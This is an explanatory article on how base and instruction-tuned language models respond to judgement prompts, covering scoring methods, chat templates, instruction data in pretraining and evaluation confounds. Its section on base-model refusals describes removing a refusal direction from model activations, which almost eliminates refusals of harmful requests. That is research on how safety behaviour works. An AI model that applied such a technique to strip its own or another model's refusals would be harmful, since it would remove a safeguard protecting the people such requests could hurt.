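# Why base language models answer with worked solutions instead of judgements, and what instruction tuning changes

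## Base models, instruction-tuned models, and how each is prompted and scored

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers usually train one in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The resulting model is called a base model. In a later stage, instruction tuning, developers train the base model on pairs of instructions and good responses. Chat applications use models that have been instruction-tuned.

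Base and instruction-tuned models can respond differently when asked for a judgement, meaning a label from a fixed set that answers a question about an item. Suppose a prompt contains a maths problem and a student's solution, and asks whether the solution is correct. A base model may solve the problem itself, or write another problem, and never give the label. This output does not show whether the model could have told a right solution from a wrong one. An evaluation therefore needs to measure separately whether a model answers in the requested form, whether its answer is right, and whether it has the relevant information at all.

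### Next-token prediction and instruction tuning

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It uses the tokens so far to compute a number for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to one. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, point out that a single pass over a text yields the model's prediction at every position. Training and one of the two scoring methods below rely on this.

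Pretraining adjusts the network so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. The quantity it minimises, the cross-entropy loss, adds up over a text of n tokens:

loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

With natural logarithms, a token the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, and one it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Sebastian Raschka explains that this objective does not specifically reward doing what a user asked or returning a particular format, but a base model can still answer many questions because its training text contains many questions with answers.

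Instruction tuning keeps the same kind of prediction and changes the data. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, write its objective as the average, over all training pairs, of

−log p(response | instruction)

The log-probability of the response is again a sum over its tokens. The model receives the instruction's tokens as input, but they add nothing to the loss. Lambert (2025) calls this prompt masking in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and also notes that developers use much lower learning rates at this stage than in pretraining. For the open model OLMo 2, the peak learning rate fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining to 1 × 10⁻⁵. If a training pair has a student's solution in its instruction and the single word "Incorrect" as its response, the masked loss trains the model to produce that word and then stop, but not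 to produce the solution.

Masking the prompt tokens is a convention that some researchers depart from. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) also includes the instruction's tokens in the loss, leaving out only the fixed formatting tokens. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) gives prompt and response tokens adjustable weights, with standard masking as the special case where prompt tokens have weight 0 and response tokens have weight 1.

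The labels "base" and "instruct" are imprecise. Many released "instruct" models have also had preference training, which uses people's or models' choices between responses, or reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Comparing a base model with its released counterpart then measures the combined effect of all this training. Pretraining data may also already contain instructions with responses. Hewitt and colleagues described this as increasingly common in 2024, so they included in their experiments a version of OLMo whose developers had not deliberately added such data.

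### One problem in three prompts

Here is a short word problem with a student's solution, set out as a zero-shot prompt, that is, with an instruction and no examples:

```
Problem: A baker fills 6 trays with 14 rolls each and
sells 50 rolls. How many rolls are left?
Student's solution: 6 × 14 = 74. 74 − 50 = 24.
There are 24 rolls left.
Answer Correct or Incorrect.
```

The student multiplied incorrectly. Six times 14 is 84, so 34 rolls are left, and the right judgement is Incorrect. Tasks like this have practical uses. Lambert recounts that the researchers who made GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, trained "verifier" models to label solutions correct or incorrect.

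A few-shot prompt puts completed examples, called demonstrations, before the item:

```
Problem: Lena has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away
10 pencils. How many does she have now?
Student's solution: 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 10 = 26.
She has 26 pencils.
Answer Correct or Incorrect: Correct

Problem: A bus carries 45 people. 18 get off and 7 get on.
How many people are on the bus?
Student's solution: 45 − 18 = 27. 27 + 7 = 35.
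There are 35 people on the bus.
Answer Correct or Incorrect: Incorrect

Problem: A baker fills 6 trays with 14 rolls each and
sells 50 rolls. How many rolls are left?
Student's solution: 6 × 14 = 74. 74 − 50 = 24.
There are 24 rolls left.
Answer Correct or Incorrect:
```

The demonstrations give the model more text to continue, without changing its weights. The prompt now ends at a point where a label has followed twice before. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) give the usual reason for adding demonstrations, which is that a base model can have difficulty inferring the task from a short prompt alone, and solved examples remove the ambiguity. They used five examples. Lambert puts the common range at three to eight or more.

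An instruction-tuned model normally receives the same words inside a chat template, a fixed set of markers that separate the user's text from the model's. For the rolls problem, the input is a marker that opens the user's turn, the zero-shot prompt, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then writes until it produces a marker that ends its turn. Some templates begin with a system message that gives general instructions. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of how to score multiple-choice questions, the prompts for base and instruction-tuned models differed only in these markers.

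The template matters because instruction tuning used it. Raschka warns that an instruction-tuned model can do much worse with a different template. A base model may not treat the markers as role labels at all. Having a template doesn't prove that a model has been instruction-tuned, since the base versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models also ship with one. *DUET* (2026) reproduces that template and uses it for its prompts.

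The three outputs below are invented, to illustrate what might follow the zero-shot prompt:

```
Output 1
Incorrect

Output 2
6 × 14 = 84. 84 − 50 = 34. There are 34 rolls left.

Output 3
Problem: A gardener plants 5 rows of 16 tulips and
picks 20. How many tulips are left?
Student's solution: 5 × 16 = 80. 80 − 20 = 60.
There are 60 tulips left.
Answer Correct or Incorrect.
```

Output 1 is the requested label. Output 2 is a good worked solution. Anyone who compares it with the student's work can see that the student went wrong, but the output contains no judgement. Output 3 continues the worksheet.

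The documentation for QSTN, a program that runs questionnaires on language models, includes a *Guide* that shows Qwen3-0.6B-Base responding to a question about how to spend a quiet afternoon, with four lettered options. When the prompt ended after the options, the model continued with a remark that "each option is answered by a percentage". When the prompt ended with the word "Answer", a colon and an opening bracket, the model wrote "A". This example uses one question and one very small model, so it shows only that changing the end of a prompt can change the response in this way.

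### Free generation

Researchers have two main ways to get a judgement from a model. In *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024) call them free generation and label scoring.

In free generation, the model writes text, and a person or program then looks for an answer in it. For the rolls problem, the model first computes a probability for every token that could follow the prompt. The software either picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling), then appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces an end marker, a chosen string such as a blank line appears, or the text reaches a length limit.

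Tsvilodub and colleagues read the outputs and classified them by hand, but most evaluations use a rule to find the answer. The rule in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) looks for the letter of a multiple-choice answer. It takes the first character of the first non-empty line if that is a permitted letter. Otherwise it searches the lines from the bottom up for a letter that stands alone, and if it finds none, it uses the raw first character.

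Suppose a researcher adapts this rule to the words Correct and Incorrect. Output 1 passes. Output 2 contains neither word, so the rule extracts no label, although the arithmetic is right. In Output 3, the search from the bottom finds "Incorrect" in the copied instruction, and the model is credited with a right judgement it never made. A cruder rule that looks for the letters "correct" anywhere would also find them inside "Incorrect". Biderman and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish both the extraction code and the raw outputs. Without them, it is hard to separate whether a model followed the format from whether its answers were correct.

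Many models now write a chain of thought, a passage of intermediate reasoning steps, before they state an answer, either because they are prompted to or because they do so by default after training. The label then comes at the end of the output, so the extraction rule has to be applied there.

### Label scoring

In label scoring the model writes nothing. The software runs the prompt through the model once and reads the probabilities for the next token. It then looks up the permitted labels, and the label with the higher probability counts as the model's answer. Suppose a base model gives these probabilities after the zero-shot prompt (the numbers are invented):

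| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "6", opening a fresh calculation | 0.40 |
| "Problem", opening a new exercise | 0.25 |
| "Incorrect" | 0.03 |
| "Correct" | 0.02 |
| all other tokens together | 0.30 |

Greedy free generation would start with "6" and probably end in a worked solution. Label scoring compares 0.03 with 0.02 and returns Incorrect. Many evaluations also rescale the two numbers so that they sum to one. *From Generation to Scoring* (2026), which describes a labelling system at LinkedIn, does this for the answers YES and NO. In the rolls example the same formula gives

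score(Incorrect) = P(Incorrect) / [P(Correct) + P(Incorrect)] = 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.6

The score would still be 0.6 if the two probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, or if they were three and two in a billion.

This is why label scoring always returns a label. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as choosing the most probable of the permitted answers. Apart from exact ties, one of them is always the most probable, even when all of them are improbable. The rescaling hides the label mass, the total probability on all permitted labels, which is 0.05 in the table.

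Real label masses can be far smaller. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the chat version of Qwen3-4B with a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question. The prompt asked how many of a hundred readers would get the question right, and permitted five numbers as answers. In the paper's example, the model put nearly all its probability on "A", an answer to the quoted question. The five numbers had a total probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹², but the scoring procedure would still have returned a forecast.

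Comparing the labels can still be informative when their mass is tiny. In another of their tests, on the question set MMLU, the labels True and False typically held no more than about one part in eight billion of the probability. The rescaled comparison still ranked the model's right answers above its wrong ones more often than chance, with an average score of 0.660, where guessing gives 0.5. Low mass shows that the model was about to write something else, but a further test is needed to determine whether the comparison carries information.

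Which option scores highest can depend on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. It may have one token for "Incorrect" and another for the same word with a space in front. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) adds the probabilities of such variants. In its example, an option with two variants at 0.25 each beats an option with one variant at 0.40, although greedy generation would write the second option. A tokeniser may also split a label into several tokens, whose probabilities are then multiplied. Each extra token lowers the product, so longer labels tend to score lower. Some evaluations correct for this by dividing the log-probability by the label's length.

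Synonyms cause a different problem, because a model might favour "Wrong" or "No", and label scoring counts neither towards Incorrect. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how different wordings of one answer split the probability between them. Wiegreffe and colleagues later showed that counting synonyms towards their labels cannot change the result if the probability outside the permitted labels is smaller than the gap between the top two labels. In the table, the outside probability is 0.95 and the gap is 0.01, so this guarantee does not apply.

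The position at which the software reads the probabilities also matters. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) first read one video model's probabilities at a position where the two answer letters held under 1% of the total. It then had each model generate some short answers, found the position where the model wrote its letter, and scored there.

Label scoring is more common for base models, which lack a question-and-answer format, while reading generated text is standard after instruction tuning, according to Lambert. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) scored open-weight models by probabilities and closed models by their generated text, because the closed models' probabilities were not available. A study that scores a base model one way and its instruction-tuned counterpart the other changes both the model and the scoring method. The two methods can disagree even on a single model.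 *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the first-token probabilities of instruction-tuned models of its time often pointed to a different answer from the one the models wrote.

With probability scoring, results can depend heavily on which text is scored. Biderman and colleagues tested pretrained models from 2022 to 2024 on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, without giving examples. They scored either the full text of each answer, with no options in the prompt, or the letter of each answer, with the options listed. Switching from full text to letters raised Mixtral-8x7B's accuracy from 56.7% to 81.3% but lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%, about what guessing among four options would give. Falcon-7B's drop cannot come from a failure to write a letter, because this method only compares the probabilities of the letters and doesn't require the model to write one.

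## Continuing a text versus carrying out an instruction

Pretraining teaches a model to continue a text by writing something that could plausibly come next, not to carry out instructions. An instruction in the prompt is part of the text to continue.

A base model can still carry out an instruction, because requests in its training text are often followed by responses that fulfil them. That text also includes lists of essay questions, worksheets with blank answer lines, and forum posts without replies. The same instruction could appear in any of these, and each would continue differently.

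### Base models that replied with more requests

In January 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a group of models it made by training the base model GPT-3 on human-written responses and people's rankings of outputs. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes some of GPT-3's failings to its training, which taught it to predict the next word of Internet text rather than to perform a user's task.

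OpenAI illustrated the difference with the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 wrote four similar requests, starting with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and followed by ones about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT wrote a sentence about people going to the moon and sending back pictures. Kahn (2022) reports in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* that Jan Leike, a researcher at OpenAI, described the same behaviour.

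GPT-3's output makes sense as a continuation of a list of writing exercises, but it doesn't show whether GPT-3 could have explained the moon landing. OpenAI suggested that the later training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because this training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. The moon-landing example doesn't test that inference.

Base models can also continue an instruction as text instead of carrying it out when they are able to do the task. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, studied GPT-3 prompts that began "Translate French to English:" and then gave a French sentence. When GPT-3 failed, it most often wrote another French sentence instead of a translation. It also sometimes wrote blanks or underscores, as if for a student to fill in the answer. Their explanation was that the model's probabilities cover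 every way that anyone might continue the prompt, including ways its writer never considered.

To avoid this, they wrote prompts that rule out the unwanted continuations. Asking for a translation of "this French sentence" helps, as does putting the sentence in quotation marks. They expected a simpler layout to be even more reliable, with "French:" before the sentence and "English:" on the next line. They tested this layout on a standard translation task using BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. One GPT-3 model scored 18.7 with OpenAI's original zero-shot wording and 33.3 with the new layout, compared with 27.9 with ten demonstrations in OpenAI's format. For a smaller model, the new layout raised the score from 15.9 to 23.5, slightly below the 25.1 the model reached with ten demonstrations.

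Each model's weights were the same under every prompt, so the low zero-shot scores understated how well the models could translate. Reynolds and McDonell therefore recommended reporting benchmark scores both with and without the cases where a model did not attempt the task.

The zero-shot rolls prompt has the same weakness as the translation prompt, because it does not rule out any of the three outputs shown earlier.

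### Prompts written as transcripts

Before instruction-tuned models were widely available, developers often got base models to act as assistants by writing the prompt as a transcript. The prompt described a conversation between a person and a helpful assistant, gave the person's request, and ended with the assistant's name and a colon, which made a helpful reply a likely continuation.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used this method at Anthropic on models with up to 52 billion parameters. They put 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's request. The software ended the reply when the model wrote "Human:", the label that opens the person's next turn. They left models without such a prompt out of the human comparisons because those models would be very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format.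 Models with only one example seemed to do worse than those with all 14.

Even when OpenAI gave GPT-3 a transcript as a prefix, meant to put it in an "instruction-following mode", human raters significantly preferred the outputs of InstructGPT, which had received further training.

Askell and colleagues also moved the effect of their prompt into the model's weights. They trained a model to make, without the prompt, the predictions that the original model made with it. The loss was

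loss = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model being trained. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. On many of the tests, the trained model did about as well as the original model did with the prompt. A model can therefore learn to behave like an assistant by learning to continue every text as if an assistant's transcript came before it.

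Not every base model can answer a request written as a transcript. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 24* (2025), a blog post, describes a test of four sizes of GPT-2 (2019) on a transcript in which the user asks for a synonym for "bright". The smallest model wrote empty turns for both speakers, and the largest wrote question marks. Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which is smaller than the two largest GPT-2 models, replied that brightness is a synonym for illumination, which responds to the request but doesn't give a synonym for "bright". It then wrote the user's next question and a reply to that. The test used greedy decoding and very few prompts, so it doesn't show how often either model would respond. The post's author guessed that Qwen3 did better mainly because it had much more training data, which was probably also better.

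### Six base models on 500 maths questions

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often base models answer questions, to find out which were suitable for reinforcement learning without prior instruction tuning, the method used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning strengthens outputs that earn a reward, so it needs a model that at least sometimes attempts an answer.

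They took 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and gave them to six base models. Three belonged to the Qwen2.5 family: a general model with 7 billion parameters, and two Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion. The others were DeepSeek-V3-Base, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model received the questions in three forms:

- With no template, the prompt was the question alone.
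- The R1 template described a conversation in which an assistant reasons and then answers, with tags to mark the two parts. It is a short transcript prompt.
- The Qwen-Math template used chat markers and a system message asking for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed final answer.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then classified each output as either an attempt to answer the question or something else, such as a continuation of the text. Its instructions were to ignore whether the answer was complete or correct.

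All three Qwen2.5 models attempted an answer 100% of the time when given only the question. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often without a template, so Liu and colleagues called it "a nearly pure base model." The Llama and DeepSeek models all answered more often with the R1 template.

The questions on this test were maths problems, so a worked solution counted as an attempt to answer. It would not count as one for the rolls prompt, so a model with an answering rate of 100% on this test might still not give a judgement when asked for one.

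Liu and colleagues also measured accuracy on five sets of maths problems, using greedy decoding and a limit of 3,000 tokens. These are the average scores of the two Qwen2.5-Math models, in per cent:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No template | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four demonstrations | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

The 7B model scored 0.0 even though it could solve many of the problems. With no template, the same weights solved 69.0% of MATH500, one of the five sets. These scores do not distinguish outputs that never reached an answer from outputs whose answer was wrong or unreadable.

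In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Base. It scored 70.1% on MATH500 with no template, against 46.8% and 41.7% with two chat-style templates. On GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the corresponding scores were 34.9%, 34.9% and 32.3%. The templates lowered scores much more on the maths problems than on the multiple-choice questions.

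The prompt also affects how much later training seems to add. Liu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with each of the three prompt forms. Given a suitable set of training questions, all three versions reached an average of about 40%. That is a gain of about 32 points over the R1 template's starting score of 7.9%, but about 7 points over the no-template score of 33.1%. Much of the apparent gain under the R1 template came from recovering performance that the unfamiliar template had disrupted.

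A model's answers can become more accurate without becoming more readable. Liu and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-V3-Base with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from that base model using reinforcement learning. R1-Zero gave fewer wrong answers to the MATH questions, but more of its outputs lacked the expected format.

To explain why the Qwen2.5 models did best without a template, Liu and colleagues proposed that their pretraining text included questions joined directly to their answers. Qwen's developers had reported using question-answer data from a chat model when they pretrained Qwen2.5-Math. Training on the joined text would minimise

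−log p(question, answer) = −log p(question) − log p(answer | question)

The last term is the instruction-tuning loss from the previous section. A model that trains on many such texts learns the same thing as it would in instruction tuning, but without chat markers. This explanation fits the results, but Liu and colleagues did not test it directly. They trained a Llama model on joined questions and answers, but used it to study later reinforcement learning with the R1 template, not how the model answers without a template.

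### Instruction data in pretraining

Several developers have since reported how much instruction data they put into pretraining. They often add it in a late phase, sometimes called mid-training, when the model trains on a smaller, more selective collection of text. The name "base model" therefore indicates which stage of training a model has finished, but not how many instructions with answers it has seen.

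The OLMo models show the change within one family. Hewitt and colleagues chose an early version because its developers had not deliberately added instruction data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the pool of mid-training data for OLMo 2 included 17.0 billion tokens from FLAN, a large collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions with answers, and 1.26 billion tokens of questions and answers from the website Stack Exchange. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a 100-billion-token mid-training mixture in which FLAN made up 5.0% and a set of instruction-tuning data 1.1%. The mixture also contained several sets of reasoning traces, which are step-by-step solutions written by other models.

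Data in instruction-tuning format can make up a larger share of pretraining. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists it as 3.45% of the planned mixture in the first stage, 22.49% in the second, and about 9% to 11% in the final stages. Multiplying these shares by the length of each stage gives roughly 570 billion tokens, or 7% of the total. By comparison, OpenAI said that all of InstructGPT's later training used at most 2% as much data as its pretraining.

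*FineInstructions* (2026) describes a method for turning ordinary documents into instructions with answers, and two pretraining sets built with it, of about 23 billion and 300 billion tokens. Every text in these sets has the word "Instruction", a request, the word "Answer" and a response. For a model pretrained only on such text, the most likely continuation of an instruction in this format is a response to it, so continuing the text and carrying out the instruction become nearly the same thing.

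Even a small share of instruction data in training can change a base model's test scores. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a controlled comparison of two training runs that started from the same partly trained model. Both used natural text, but one also included 7% instruction data. The added data raised the score on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, by about 7 points, and brought similar gains on several other tests. The developers noted that this was enough to reorder public leaderboards. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from new knowledge and how much from familiarity with questions and answers.

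The effect also appears in UltraBERT, which learns by filling in missing words rather than predicting the next token. Instruction data made up 2.5% of its pretraining text, and according to *UltraBERT* (2026), the model can follow instructions to some extent without demonstrations or tuning.

The result of comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version depends on the base model's pretraining data. If that data included many questions with answers, instruction tuning may appear to have a smaller effect than it would for a model like GPT-3.

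### Refusals by base models

Base models sometimes refuse requests, which many researchers had attributed entirely to later training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They counted an output as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

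LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests even though its web data predates ChatGPT, so leaked chatbot text doesn't seem to explain its refusals. Leaked text could explain refusals by models with pretraining data collected after November 2022, which can contain refusals written by ChatGPT. LLaMA 1's refusals were usually short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations.

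Another possible explanation for the refusals is the prompt format. Every prompt marked one speaker's turn and then opened a turn for the other, usually with the word "assistant". A reader pointed out in the comments that human assistants also decline harmful instructions, so a refusal is a plausible next line. The researchers later tried Pythia 12B, whose training data is public. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers. When the prompt opened with a sentence describing a helpful and polite assistant, the model refused all of them, although in many cases by saying that it did not understand or could not help.

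Kissane and colleagues also computed a direction in each model's activation space by taking the difference between its average internal activations on 32 harmful instructions and on 32 harmless ones. Removing this direction from the base versions of Qwen and Gemma almost eliminated refusals. A direction computed from the chat version also worked in the base version, which suggests that later training strengthened an existing mechanism. In LLaMA 1, removing the direction from the base model did not stop its refusals. Three models are too few to show whether this difference comes from the training data or from LLaMA 1's weaker abilities.

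### What a base model's answers show about its reasoning

If a base model only continues text, a wrong answer may not be a failed attempt at the right one. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position: On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, built an argument on this point. It has four premises:

1. Researchers should evaluate a model on what its training optimised it to do.
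2. Pretraining optimises a base model for likely text, which need not be correct or logically valid.
3. Better pretraining data does not remove this mismatch, because good textbooks contain wrong answers on purpose.
4. Instruction tuning does optimise for correct answers, because its data consists of instructions with successful responses, and the chat template marks where such a response should begin.

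They conclude that researchers cannot treat a base model's output as an attempt at the right answer, or assume that errors found in base models persist in instruction-tuned ones.

Their example for the first premise is a program trained to tell benign tumours from malignant ones. If someone used it to predict patients' gender and it did worse for older patients, this would not show that such programs are biased when trained to predict gender. For the third premise, they found passages in OLMo 2's pretraining data that work through common mistakes in economics and statistics. A base model trained on such passages might continue a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain why C is wrong. A program that extracts only the letter would record C as the model's answer.

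Chan and colleagues call this problem the instruction-following confound. A calculation with invented numbers shows its effect. Suppose 60% of a base model's labels are genuine attempts to judge the item, and 90% of these are right. The other 40% are labels that the model wrote as part of some other kind of text, and half of them happen to be right. The accuracy is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

A model that always attempts a judgement and is right 74% of the time gets the same score. All of these outputs contain a readable label, so discarding outputs without one would not distinguish the two cases.

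Right answers can also mislead, because a model can reach them without logic. Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, prompts such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,". The valid conclusion is that Sam made dinner, but a model can produce it by finding the name that has appeared only once and copying that name and the words after it. To check for this, they changed the second sentence to "Sam made dinner." The same copying now gives "Ann had lunch", which does not follow, since Sam might make dinner for other reasons.

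The researchers made 7,600 such pairs. Most of the models usually gave the copied sentence in both versions, so they would have seemed to reason well if tested on only the first version.

The experiment supports the warning about right answers, but Chan and colleagues only compared the outputs with what copying would produce. They did not check whether the models copied internally. They tested no instruction-tuned models, so the results do not show whether instruction tuning would remove the pattern. The prompts contained no instruction, so the experiment does not measure how often a base model ignores one.

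The first premise is too strong if it means that an ability outside the training objective cannot be measured. If the tumour program predicted gender correctly for 95% of patients in a group with equal numbers of men and women, its outputs would have to contain information about gender, whatever its developers had trained it to do. Similarly, a base model that separates right solutions from wrong ones far more often than chance must be using some information related to correctness. Paired items like those about Ann and Sam help show whether that information is only a surface pattern. Failure is harder to interpret, because a base model may have had the information but continued the text in some other way.

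The third premise shows that a base model could give a wrong answer because it is continuing a text about mistakes. It does not show how often this happens, which Chan and colleagues did not measure. The rate probably varies with the model and the prompt. In Liu and colleagues' study, the Qwen2.5 models always attempted the maths questions when they had no template, so failure to attempt the task cannot explain their wrong answers in that condition. It could explain many of the wrong answers DeepSeek-V3-Base gave without a template.

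Chan and colleagues accept that instruction data in pretraining blurs the line between the two kinds of model, but reply that developers choose instruction-tuning data for its correct responses, while pretraining data also contains faulty reasoning that nobody has tried to remove. This argument is strong for a model trained mostly on unfiltered web text, but weaker for one whose pretraining ends with a large share of selected questions and answers. Chan and colleagues also accept that demonstrations could in principle control for the confound, but warn that a model may only imitate the demonstrations' format or their mix of labels.

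The evidence from refusals is mixed on the second conclusion. Qwen and Gemma seem to use the same internal mechanism to refuse before and after chat training, while LLaMA 1 may not. A finding about a base model may therefore hold for its instruction-tuned version, but researchers need to test that version to know.

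## Why a problem in the prompt draws a solution instead of a judgement

Chan and colleagues warned about labels that a base model writes for the wrong reasons. On a task like the rolls problem, a base model may also solve the problem instead of writing a label. There appears to be no published count of how often this happens. A few studies come close to measuring it, and others test parts of possible explanations, mostly on models that have had further training.

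### What models wrote in place of a label

A 2024 paper on self-improvement, also called *Mind the Gap* but unrelated to the scoring study above, used only base models. Each model wrote 128 solutions to every maths question and then rated them, with four demonstrations in the prompt. One method used the probability of the label "Correct" as the rating. In others, the model wrote a justification and a score, and a program extracted the score. The researchers kept only the highly rated solutions and measured how much the share of right answers rose.

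For Qwen-2 0.5B, Llama-2 7B and other small models, almost none of the rating methods produced a gain, although these models could solve some of the problems. The researchers suggested that the models could not follow instructions or reason well enough. Their measure cannot distinguish between these two weaknesses, because the gain would be zero whether a model wrote new solutions, chose labels at random or judged badly.

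*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested how well models assign security threats to the categories of STRIDE, a scheme that includes spoofing and tampering. Some outputs lacked a usable label and instead described the threat, explained the categories, or contained computer code or unrelated text. These failures were more common in smaller models and in models prompted without their chat template.

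The clearest reports of solving in place of judging come from models fine-tuned on mathematics. *MR-GSM8K* (2023) showed models 1,428 right and 1,571 wrong solutions to maths questions, and asked whether each was correct. These are the results for two maths-tuned models and one general chat model, in per cent:

| Model | Demonstrations | Right solutions labelled correct | Wrong solutions labelled incorrect |
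|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 0 | 77.3 | 52.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 3 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| MetaMath-70B | 0 | 7.8 | 0.3 |
| MetaMath-70B | 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama3-70B | 0 | 67.6 | 83.0 |
| Llama3-70B | 3 | 89.3 | 66.0 |

A model that always gave a label would have to get almost every judgement backwards to score near zero in both columns. It is much more likely that the maths-tuned models gave no usable label. The researchers saw these models go back to answering the question more often than general chat models did.

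Four explanations could account for this behaviour, in base models as well as tuned ones:

- In training text, problems are mostly followed by solutions, and seldom by judgements of solutions.
- A judgement has many possible wordings, which share its probability, so each one may be less likely than the start of a solution.
- Training on a lot of mathematics strengthens the habit of solving.
- A model may need to solve a problem before it can judge someone else's solution.

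More than one of these explanations could apply to the same output, but they predict different effects from changing the prompt, the decoding method or the training data.

### Inferring the kind of document

Textbooks, answer keys and forum threads usually follow a maths problem with a solution. Marked student work is probably much rarer in training text. A base model that has learned these frequencies would assign more probability to a solution than to a label, even if it could judge the student's work.

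Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a language model uses its prompt to infer a hidden property of the text, one that also varied between the documents in its training data. If that property is the kind of document, the probability of an output is

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(d | prompt) × P(output | d, prompt)

The sum runs over every kind of document d. The first factor is the probability that the prompt comes from a document of that kind, and the second is the probability of the output in such a document.

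Here is the calculation for the zero-shot rolls prompt, with invented numbers and three kinds of document:

| Kind of document | Probability given the prompt | Probability of a label next | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise with solution | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Exam sheet | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Grading record | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 |

The products add up to 0.102, so the model gives a label about 10% of the time. The rate is low because the prompt looks less like a grading record, where the model would nearly always give a label, than like some other kind of text.

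Now suppose the prompt also contains two demonstrations, each twenty times as likely to appear in a grading record as in either of the other documents. By Bayes' rule, each demonstration multiplies the weight of the grading record by 20, which takes it from 0.1 to 40. The other weights stay at 0.6 and 0.3. Dividing all three by their total, 40.9, gives probabilities of about 0.978 for the grading record, 0.015 for the exercise and 0.007 for the exam sheet. The probability of a label is then

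0.978 × 0.9 + 0.015 × 0.01 + 0.007 × 0.02 ≈ 0.88

One demonstration would have raised the probability of a label to 62%. In this example, no number of demonstrations could raise it above 90%, because even a grading record has a label at that point only 90% of the time. The calculation treats the demonstrations as independent evidence, so it would overstate the effect of two nearly identical ones.

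Anyone can split a probability this way, so the formula explains the model's behaviour only if the kinds of document in the training data determine how the model continues a prompt. Researchers can test that by changing the data.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, ran such a test on the base model Olmo-3-7B, though they studied how it solves problems, not how it judges solutions. In its mid-training data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces begin with "Okay". When the researchers started the model's response with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", it solved 78% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 42% when it wrote the opening itself. When a response started with a line break and "Answer", the model tended to give a short answer without working.

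They then replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the mid-training data and trained the model again from the same checkpoint. When responses started with "Chicken", the model trained on the original data solved 2.4% of the problems, and the one trained on the edited data solved 37.2%. On one factorisation problem, the first model continued "Chicken" with an invented problem about chicken nuggets, while the second solved the original problem.

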